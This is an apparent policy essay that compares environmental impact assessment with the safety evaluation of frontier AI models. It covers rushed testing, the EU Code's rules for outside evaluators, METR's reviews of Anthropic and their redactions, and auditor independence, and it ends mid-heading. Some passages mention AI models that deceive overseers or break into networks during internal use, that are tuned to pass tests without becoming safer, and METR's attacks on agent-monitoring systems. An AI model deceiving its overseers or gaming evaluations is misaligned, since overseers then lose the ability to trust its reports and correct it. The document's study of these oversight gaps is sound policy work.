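A developer can keep all the tests in its framework but allow less time to run them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

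OpenAI could be right about the efficiency. A computer can mark thousands of exam questions overnight, and an agency that already has good maps does not need a year to draw new ones. But some tests can't be hurried. An uplift study has to wait for novices to learn and do a task, and a model may still be making progress on a hard hacking problem after tens of hours, as GPT-5.3-Codex was. If testers have four days, they may skip these tests or stop them early, and the model will then look safer than it is.

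No one declares an emergency in such cases. The developer picks a release date, often with a rival's date in mind, and testing has to fit into the time left. The executive order of June 2026 does not change this, because it offers the government at most 30 days of early access. Outsiders could judge a short testing period much better if system cards listed when each evaluator got access, which version was tested, and which planned tests were not completed.

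### The EU Code's 15 business days

The EU Code of Practice allows a delay that resembles a waiver but is much more limited. Under Measure 7.7, a company that has signed the code may send its model report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without undue delay, giving its reasons for finding the risks acceptable and any material changes in the risks.

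The signatory does not have to show that the release is urgent, so it can use the delay for ordinary commercial reasons. But the delay applies only to the full report. The signatory must still finish the risk assessment before release, and the Code sets the deadline. A regulator judges whether the signatory deserves the extra time, whereas a mining company that wants a 14-day review from Interior only has to ask for it in writing.

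The drawback is that for three weeks the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without the test results behind it, while the public is already using the model. If the full report then shows that the testers missed something, the AI Office can demand changes or restrict the model. Those measures work when the company runs the model on its own servers, but not when people have already downloaded the weights.

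## Assessors chosen and paid by the applicant

A project can go through a full study on an ordinary timetable and still escape scrutiny if the people who write the study depend on the applicant for work. Suppose the mining company hires a consulting firm to assess its nine-mile road. The firm's biologist must decide which month to survey the trout, how far downstream to look, and whether to call the expected silt "minor" or "moderate". A competent biologist could defend several answers to each question, and the company will take the firm's answers into account when it hires a consultant for its next mine.

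Consultant capture occurs when an assessor's dependence on the applicant shifts judgements like these in the applicant's favour. It differs from fraud, such as inventing a fish count, because it is harder to prove. Another survey can expose an invented count, but it is hard to prove that an impact rated "minor" should have been rated "moderate". Consultant capture also differs from ordinary paid expertise, because the applicant may benefit from a wrong assessment. A company that hires an engineer to design a culvert wants the design to be right, since it will have to pay if the culvert washes away.

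Capture can occur even when every assessor is honest. Suppose four firms could assess the road, and each has a 70 percent chance of finding a significant effect. If an outsider picks the firm at random, the chance of a favourable report is 30 percent. If the company chooses and can predict each firm's finding from its past reports, it can get a favourable report as long as at least one of the four would find no significant effect. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent, if the firms reach their views independently.

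### Who writes NEPA documents

Federal agencies often lack the staff to write an impact statement for every applicant, so many turned to third-party contracting, in which the applicant pays a consulting firm and the agency directs the firm's work. For impact statements, the government-wide regulations of 1978 required the agency to choose the firm and the firm to sign a declaration that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome. Applicants could write the shorter environmental assessments themselves, but the agency had to make its own evaluation.

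The White House council loosened both safeguards in 2020. Applicants could prepare their own impact statements under an agency's direction, and a firm with an interest in the outcome had to disclose that interest but could still do the work. In 2023 Congress amended NEPA itself to let applicants prepare these documents, but it did not require their consultants to disclose anything. The government-wide disclosure rule ended in 2025 with the rest of the council's regulations.

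The Interior Department finished rewriting its procedures in February 2026, rescinding more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations and moving most of them into a handbook, according to Northey and Streater's *Interior claws back NEPA regs* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Interior Softens Environmental Permitting Rules to Spur Economy* (2026) reports that one new section covers how the department relies on reviews that applicants or their contractors write. Courts rarely hold an agency to its own guidance, so the move to a handbook leaves opponents with less to enforce if officials check an applicant's draft carelessly.

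When the mining company's name is on the cover, readers at least know whose view the document presents. But the arrangement relies on the agency to check the document, and an agency with too few biologists to write a study may also have too few to find the mistakes in one.

### The Keystone XL contractors

The best-known American dispute over a consultant's ties concerned Keystone XL, a pipeline the Canadian company TransCanada wanted to build from the Alberta oil sands to Nebraska. The route crossed the border, so TransCanada needed a permit from the State Department, which had little experience with pipelines. For the first impact statement, TransCanada ran the bidding for a consultant and recommended candidates. The department chose Cardno Entrix, whose marketing material described TransCanada as a major client. In February 2012 the department's inspector general reported no improper influence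 on the choice, but recommended better screening for conflicts of interest.

The department used a different firm, Environmental Resources Management (ERM), for a supplementary statement. In 2013 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that officials had blacked out parts of the ERM staff biographies, including references to earlier work for TransCanada. Environmental groups also alleged that ERM had failed to disclose a link with TransCanada through a pipeline venture in Alaska. The inspector general investigated again and found in February 2014 that the department had largely followed its procedure for choosing a contractor, had sometimes been stricter than it required, and had reached reasonable conclusions about conflicts of interest. The office also criticised the department's record-keeping and said that fuller public disclosure would have reduced suspicion.

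These findings clear the selection process, but the inspector general did not examine whether the study was right. ERM's statement concluded that the pipeline was unlikely to change the rate of extraction from the oil sands much, because the oil would otherwise travel by rail. That conclusion depended partly on the price of oil, since rail costs more than a pipeline and producers might not be able to afford it if oil were cheap. After prices fell, the Environmental Protection Agency wrote in February 2015 that the department should revisit the question. There is no evidence that ERM chose its assumptions to please TransCanada. But a consultant who wanted to please the client could do so most easily through an assumption about future oil prices, and a review of disclosure forms would not detect it.

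President Obama refused the permit in November 2015, so an applicant-funded study with a favourable conclusion did not decide the outcome.

### What a conflict has to do before it matters in court

American courts have seldom thrown out a study because of who wrote it. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the port authority that wanted to expand an airport in Toledo had chosen the consultant for the impact statement. The D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Aviation Administration had broken the rules by not choosing the consultant itself and not obtaining a disclosure statement. The court left the impact statement in force but told the agency to obtain the disclosure and deal with any conflict of interest it revealed.

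The Tenth Circuit set out the general test in *Associations Working for Aurora's Residential Environment v. Colorado Department of Transportation* (1998). Residents opposed a plan to rebuild a highway interchange and argued that the engineering firm that prepared the impact statement stood to gain from the project's design work. The court said a breach of the conflict rule invalidates a statement only if it compromised the "objectivity and integrity" of the process. Close supervision by officials can cure a breach, and the court found that the state and federal highway agencies had supervised the firm closely enough.

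The *Aurora* test avoids the waste of repeating three years of work when a firm forgot a form but the study is sound. It also allows for the fact that the engineers who know most about interchanges usually make their living by building them.

A challenger would have to show that the firm's interest affected the study, which is hard to prove because the study itself will rarely contain evidence of it. The test also relies on supervision by an agency that may want the project too, as the Colorado highway department did.

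### Consultants in China

Many Chinese assessment firms used to belong to the environmental bureaus that approved their reports, and officials could profit from both preparing and approving them. In 2015 the environment ministry ordered the firms to separate from the bureaus. This addressed the firms' dependence on the regulator, but developers continued to choose and pay them.

In 2020 residents of Shenzhen read an environmental assessment that a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had written for the city's transport bureau. It covered the dredging of a shipping channel in Shenzhen Bay, an important stop for migrating birds, but mentioned Zhanjiang, a port city several hundred kilometres away, more than 30 times. The city halted the public consultation and opened an investigation. Such copying is closer to fraud or negligence than to capture, and one scandal doesn't show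 how common it is. But one would expect it in a market where clients need a finished report and gain little from its accuracy.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how much difference the hiring arrangement makes comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Court cases and scandals can't show this, because nobody knows what another assessor would have found.

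Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollution in the air and waste water. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

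The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed system and left the rest as they were. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
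- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy.

The researchers based the accuracy payments on the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant, measured in standard deviations. They averaged the gaps for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

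Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to seem implausible. Under the reform, false readings of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80 percent.

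Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot explain the result.

Plants in the reform also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because accurate reports exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties, which it kept for large violations.

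Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argued that each needs the others. Auditors who are paid more but not re-checked can still take bribes. Auditors who are re-checked but not randomly assigned still want a reputation for leniency. Auditors who are randomly assigned but paid too little still skip measurements. The researchers also had some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy payments helped by themselves. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers cautioned that the results might not hold in other industries or countries.

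### From measurements to forecasts

An auditor in Gujarat measured something that already existed, so a second person could repeat the measurement ten days later. An impact statement predicts what will happen to a river over 30 years. Nobody can check that prediction, or pay the forecaster for its accuracy, until long after the permit has been issued.

The experiment is still relevant to environmental assessment, because every forecast starts from measurements and many of those can be checked. Someone could count the trout again, rerun the model of how silt moves downstream, or check whether the stated traffic on the road matches the mine's own production plan. But random re-checks would help much less with the choice between "minor" and "moderate". For these judgements, only the changes to hiring and payment carry over, and the experiment cannot show how well those would work without re-checks.

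AI evaluation falls between the two. A score on a hacking test is a measurement that another team can repeat, but the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is a forecast based on such scores, assumptions about criminals, and the strength of the developer's safeguards.

### Independent external evaluators under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on outside testers. Its Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and if the developer doesn't control their conclusions. They must also have the relevant skills and suitable information security. The signatory must give them enough access, information, time and computing power. It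 may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which stops it from training its model on the evaluators' questions.

The Code has two exemptions. The first covers a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second covers a signatory that searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that uses the second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

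The second exemption is sensible for a young field, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons. It also gives developers little reason to help the field grow. A company that offered a short testing period and a poor fee might receive no acceptable applications and then qualify for the exemption. The AI Office would have to check the terms of the call to tell whether evaluators were scarce or the offer was bad.

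The Code lets developers choose their evaluators. Its definition of independence excludes an evaluator that depends on one developer's fees, but not one that hopes for repeat business from all of them. Gujarat's rules had a similar gap, since an auditor with 15 clients did not depend on any one of them but still profited from a reputation for leniency.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is probably the most closely watched outside evaluator, and its work for Anthropic shows what a voluntary arrangement can achieve. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts and other private material, but METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked if the developer had been trying to game the review.

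The reviews since then have included real criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found the evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the public record suggested that the model lacked the necessary ability.

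The next review covered the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models' abilities were limited. It judged Anthropic's report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

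In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR published the first results of this deeper access on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said that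 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

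The companion review shows the value of the access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As background, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was not yet making the company's research twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version alone could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed.

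Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed, but the November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redactions even though its terms were better. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen only a report, whereas the November team had seen the company's research data. Deeper access lets an evaluator learn more, but it also exposes more information that the developer wants to protect. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show competitors how to move faster.

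That reason is plausible, and spreading methods for faster AI development could be dangerous. But Anthropic alone decided which details it applied to. The State Department's blacked-out biographies posed a similar problem on a smaller scale. In both cases, readers have to trust the people who can see the withheld evidence.

### How independent METR is

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these reviews, but it does accept free tokens, which are credits for using Anthropic's models. It also lists access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its money comes from donors. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. With that much support, METR doesn't need any one developer's credits to keep operating.

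*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would forbid such ties, that tokens are worth cash, that some of METR's funding may trace back to investors in Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The funding link is partly conjecture, as SE Gyges acknowledged for one grant.

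The published criticism counts against the claim that METR simply approves what Anthropic gives it. A captured evaluator would probably not have announced that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold, or told readers that the best evidence was missing. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in May, October and November. That conclusion may have been right each time, but the redactions make it hard for anyone else to check.

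SE Gyges's point about revocable access is the most serious one. A Gujarat plant could not dismiss an auditor who found too much sulphur dioxide, but Anthropic can decline individual requests from METR and could choose a different evaluator next year. METR has kept publishing critical findings under those conditions, to the credit of both organisations, but the arrangement depends on both continuing to behave well. A less principled developer could set up the same arrangement with a more agreeable evaluator.

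METR also relied on Anthropic's own records for the November assessment. Brinsa reported that METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. The engineering colleges in Gujarat, by contrast, took their own samples from the chimney instead of reading the plant's logbook. METR does hands-on testing too, when it evaluates models before release. In two exercises of about three weeks each, its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents and found new weaknesses in both.

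### Audit duties and proposals for auditors

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Developers won't be able to cancel an audit because they disliked the last one, as they could under a voluntary arrangement. But a yearly requirement doesn't by itself make auditors independent. Gujarat had one for years while auditors reported false readings. If developers hire their own auditors, as is usual, the benefit will depend on whether anyone checks the auditors' work. California's SB 1047, for example, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required each developer to hire its own auditor.

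*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers now grant private access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. It proposes a fuller scheme, with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

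Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The lowest of their four levels matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they thought neither of the top two levels was yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Their emphasis on supervising auditors partly offsets that concern, because supervision would make their own employers' work harder.

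The supervisor would be a government-approved nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. When Congress created that body, three former heads of the US securities regulator urged Congress to also make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

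| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who repeats the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, reform | Random assignment | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| NEPA impact statement, 1978 rules | The agency | Usually the applicant | Nobody routinely; the agency reviews the text |
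| NEPA document by the sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor | Nobody routinely; the agency reviews the text |
| EU Code evaluators | The developer | Left open, but no financial dependence | Nobody routinely |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives tokens | Nobody routinely |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The developer, on standard terms | Left open, with disclosure | No fixed share; a supervisor reviews auditors |

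### What AI evaluators could copy from Gujarat

None of the AI arrangements has random assignment or routine re-checks. For test scores, re-checks would be easier to add than random assignment. After the developer or its evaluator has reported, a regulator could pick one result in five and have a second team repeat the test on the same version of the model with the same tools. The developer would have to keep that version available, and nobody would know in advance which results the regulator would choose.

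A second test of an AI model gives less certainty than a second pollution reading. If one team reports that a model can complete 8 of 15 simulated attacks and another gets it to complete 12, the first team failed to draw out the model's full ability. If both teams report 8, they may have found the model's limit or missed a better way of using it. A second test can therefore catch a careless or lenient evaluator, but agreement between two teams does not prove that a model is safe. Rewarding the second team for finding abilities that the first one missed would help.

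Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations because the field is small. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few evaluators have the skill and security to test them. Security is a real constraint. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But even with only three qualified evaluators, a regulator could draw one by lot and pay it from a levy on all developers. The developer would then have no reason to care which of the three had been lenient in the past.

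Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the most serious risk, that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standard claims about this risk that an outsider could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. A developer may also have trained its model to do well on the available tests without making it any safer. An auditor in Gujarat knew the legal limit for sulphur dioxide and how to measure it. Even a fully independent evaluator would have no such limit or method for loss of control, and would have to rely on expert judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can debate it and work out standards. Redactions like those in November obstruct this, even when the evaluator is honest and the developer has good reasons for them.

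## Committing to the project before the assessment is done

An honest assessor with plenty of time may still make no difference if officials have already committed to the project. Suppose the Forest Service signs a contract in March promising the mining company a permit for its nine-mile road, and the agency's biologists survey the two streams in June. If they find that silt would kill the trout, the agency can refuse the permit only by breaking its contract, so officials will be tempted to interpret the survey in the road's favor.

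An agency commits prematurely when its choice becomes hard to reverse before the assessment is finished. It may lawfully have a preferred option before then. The Forest Service, for example, can announce that it favours the northern route for a road, and even name that route as its preference in a draft impact statement, as long as it can still choose another route or no road.

### Why a late study favours approval

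Money already spent on a project can change whether even an unbiased official should approve it. Suppose a road would bring $12 million in benefits, cost $10 million to build and do $5 million of damage, $3 million of it during construction. The building cost and the damage together exceed the benefits by $3 million, so an official who compares them before work begins should refuse.

If the company has already built the road, the official can't recover the construction money or undo the first $3 million of damage. Keeping the road brings $12 million in benefits for $2 million in further damage, while tearing it out costs, say, another $1 million, so the same official should now approve it. On these figures, a road must bring more than $15 million in benefits to pass a study before construction but just over $1 million to pass one afterwards, which gives a company that understands this a good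 reason to build first.

American judges recognised the problem early. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the commission had licensed nuclear plants before NEPA and refused to consider changes to them until construction was finished. According to *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act*, a digest of rulings, the D.C. Circuit thought it better to delay a plant while protection was still possible than to wait until corrections cost too much.

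### The whaling agreement in *Metcalf v. Daley*

The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, kept their right to hunt whales in an 1855 treaty. They stopped hunting in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. The whales recovered, and the government took them off the endangered list in 1994. The next year the tribe asked the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency responsible for whales, to help it get a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission.

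The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) gives the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement to propose the quota and help manage the hunt |
| June 1996 | The United States proposes the quota, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| June 1997 | Opponents complain that NOAA has done no NEPA review |
| August 1997 | NOAA publishes a draft environmental assessment, 28 days after promising one |
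| 13 October 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a new agreement |
| 17 October 1997 | NOAA issues the final assessment and a finding of no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The Whaling Commission meets and goes on to approve a quota |

The court held that agencies must complete their NEPA documents before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and that NOAA had made such a commitment in March 1996. NOAA could have made its support conditional on the review finding no significant effect, but it didn't. If the review had found one, NOAA would have had to prepare an impact statement and might have had to break its contract. The judges thought it highly likely that this pressure had slanted the assessment. They pointed to a passage where NOAA warned that appearing to withdraw its support would cause a dispute with the tribe, a concern unrelated to whether the hunt would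 harm the whales.

The judges limited their ruling to the unusual facts of the case. An agency can still discuss a proposal, support it or name a preferred option before the review. They contrasted the whaling contract with an earlier case's tentative timber schedule, which the Forest Service could still change.

The court cancelled the finding of no significant impact, suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment. It worried that officials who had already promised their support could not look at the question afresh, and it considered making them go straight to a full impact statement. It left that choice to the agencies, but said they would have to prove they had been objective in any later lawsuit.

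The government wrote another short assessment and approved a quota again. It lost the second case, *Anderson v. Evans*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have prepared an impact statement, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The tribe had killed one whale in 1999, between the first approval and the first ruling, and did not get a new federal waiver until 2024, after a full impact statement.

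### The dissent and the test of commitment

Judge Kleinfeld, who dissented in *Metcalf*, argued that the assessment had come in time because nobody could yet kill a whale. In March 1996 the hunt still needed the Whaling Commission's approval, which looked unlikely, and then new American regulations. The second agreement did not oblige NOAA to issue those regulations. Kleinfeld relied on *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a case about oil and gas leases in national forests. In that case the Ninth Circuit had let the government postpone its impact statement for leases that still allowed it to forbid all surface activity, but not for leases that gave up that power.

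He also objected that the majority had found no mistake in the assessment. The documents ran to 200 pages of costly research, and he saw no sense in paying for them before the hunt was possible. He predicted that if judges punished agencies for recording a preference, officials would stop writing their preferences down and choose assessors who already knew what the officials wanted.

He was probably right that NOAA could have backed out. But an agency can be free to refuse and still have strong reasons not to, and, as with a captured consultant, their effect may not show in the assessment's text. A clause making NOAA's promise conditional on the review would have met both judges' concerns with almost no downside. The majority's timing rule relied partly on the government-wide regulations that have since been repealed, so less regulatory text supports it today.

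### The wind farm at Derrybrien

In *Metcalf*, the study at least came before the approved hunt. At Derrybrien, in the west of Ireland, a subsidiary of the state-owned electricity company built 70 wind turbines on a mountain bog without a proper assessment. A landslide during construction in 2003 pushed thousands of cubic metres of peat down the mountain, according to RTÉ's *Substitute consent refused for controversial Galway wind farm*.

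Wind farms were not on the EIA Directive's lists when the developer applied for the first two phases, but the work included digging peat and building roads, which were listed. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (C-215/06, 2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Ireland should have ensured a proper assessment before granting consent.

The court also condemned Ireland's system of "retention permission", which let a developer build first and then apply for a permission with the same effect as an ordinary one, without having to show exceptional circumstances. The court accepted that a country may sometimes regularise an unlawful project, but only as an exception and only if developers cannot use the procedure to get round the rules. It reasoned that developers may not otherwise bother to find out beforehand whether they need an assessment.

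Ireland created a new procedure for such cases, but neither the operator nor the authorities used it at Derrybrien. The European Commission sued again, in case C-261/18. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019) announced a fine of €5 million plus €15,000 a day until Ireland complied. The court held that the duty to assess continues after a plant starts running, and that the late study must cover the harm already done as well as future harm. The authorities may have to change or withdraw the consent as a result. This applies even though the deadline for challenging the original consents in Irish courts had passed.

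The operator applied for retrospective consent in August 2020. Ireland's planning board refused it on 4 February 2022, and the following month the operator decided to close the wind farm, according to the Irish Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*. By then the fines had passed €17 million.

Derrybrien shows that a late assessment can end in refusal, but the refusal came only after two European judgments and daily fines, more than 18 years after the landslide. Ireland also lost a working wind farm that might have been built on a more stable site if the assessment had been done earlier.

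### India's retrospective clearances

Since 2006 India has required "prior environmental clearance" for listed projects and banned construction without it, but many developers built anyway. In 2017 the environment ministry opened a six-month window in which existing violators could apply for clearance, subject to an assessment of the damage and payment for repairs and compensation. In 2021 it offered a similar route with no closing date through an office memorandum, an internal administrative instruction.

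On 16 May 2025 two Supreme Court judges struck down both measures and barred the government from issuing similar ones (Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court bars Central government from granting retrospective environmental clearance*). Property developers asked for a review, and on 18 November the court withdrew the judgment by two votes to one, warning of "devastating effects" on finished and nearly finished projects. Supporters of late clearance had argued that the money already invested would be wasted, according to Mongabay India's *Supreme Court rolls back order banning post facto environmental clearance* (2025).

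The recall only reopened the case, which three judges decided on 29 July 2026. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III* (2026) summarises their ruling. The judges held that prior clearance is the rule. The 2017 window was lawful because it covered only projects already in breach on a fixed date and gave them a limited time to apply. The 2021 memorandum was unlawful because it had neither limit and because officials cannot override a formal regulation with an internal instruction. The government may open another narrow window, but only through a formal notification.

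Indian law sets penalties for building without clearance but does not specify what should happen to the building. According to SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance Regime?* (2026), the judges filled that gap by holding that the site should ordinarily be restored. That can mean closing the project, demolishing it where warranted and charging the developer for the repairs.

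Yet the judges left in force every clearance already granted, including those under the memorandum they had just declared unlawful, though people can still challenge individual clearances on other grounds. Revoking them would have affected public projects worth nearly 200 billion rupees, among them an airport and a 962-bed hospital. The judges reasoned that demolishing these projects and rebuilding them after a fresh clearance would do more environmental harm than leaving them alone, which is hard to dispute in the hospital's case.

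The relief may encourage other developers to build before they have approval. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* (2026) called it more generous than the court's own doctrine allowed. The judges had faulted the memorandum for treating violators much like companies that obeyed the law, then gave similar treatment to everyone who had already applied. Dutta (2026), in *A weak legal foundation*, thought the judgment unlikely to deter future violators. It does close the permanent route, so a company that builds first now has to count on the government opening a new window for late approvals. But developers have seen the government do that before, and have seen judges protect the finished buildings.

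### Which moment commits an AI developer

Because an AI developer does not wait for a permit, it commits to a model gradually rather than with a single signature. At each of four points, deciding against the model becomes harder.

The first is the start of training. The company commits much of its money here, months before anyone can test the finished model, and that spending will influence every later decision. Training also creates weights that somebody could steal. But forecasts from smaller models are a poor guide to particular dangerous abilities, so Judge Kleinfeld's complaint about paying for a study too early has more force here than it had in *Metcalf*. Reviewers can still assess what is already knowable, such as whether the company's security is good enough for the model it hopes to build and whether it could have the next tier's safeguards ready in time.

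When a company first uses a model internally, testers can measure what it does. The model also starts to act on real systems, writing code the company will rely on and perhaps helping to train its successor. It can deceive its overseers or break into a network before it is released. Staff soon depend on it, which makes it harder to withdraw. The main difficulty with a rule against internal use before assessment is that testing is itself a kind of use, so the rule needs an exception for closed tests. Early versions also change quickly, so a full assessment of one may be out of date by release.

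Limited access gives outsiders their first chance to misuse the model, but it also lets the company learn what its own testers missed. The company can cut off a few hundred customers far more easily than millions, so a small trial can be closer to a preference for release than a commitment to it, provided the company is really willing to end the trial. But "limited" has no fixed size, and a preview open to every subscriber could be called limited while giving almost no protection.

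Public release has practical advantages as the deadline for an assessment, because the version is final, the date is easy to check, and the number of people who could misuse the model jumps. If the company lets people download the weights, release also can't be undone. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still withdraw it, but by then it has announced a date and customers have made plans, so a bad test result is hardest to act on.

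The question in *Metcalf*, applied to these points, has a different answer for each risk. A company can no longer rule out theft once valuable weights exist, loss of control once the model can reach real systems, or misuse once outsiders have access. A developer that leaves its only serious assessment until release will be late for the first two. Assessing in stages doesn't have to multiply the work, because signatories of the EU Code may reuse earlier parts of an assessment that still fit the model (Samwald et al.).

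### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card on 16 April. The card was short and gave little detail on dangerous abilities, though Google later added more. Google said it had tested the model before release and planned to publish the card when the model left its experimental stage.

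The model card's late publication does not show that Google tested the model late. If Google had finished its safety tests by March, it had the results when it decided to release the model and was only slow to share them. But outsiders could not check that, and by the time they could look for flaws in the card, the model was already in wide use. By calling the release experimental, Google also treated the public's first access as coming before the event that required a report.

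This has since changed. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro the day it released the model in November 2025. California's SB 53 now requires the transparency report by the time of deployment. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an "experimental" release falls under that exception. The argument would be weak for a product that anyone can use, but stronger for a preview with a few hundred invited testers. Under the EU Code, the AI Office should have the developer's report by release, unless the 15-business-day delay applies.

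### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

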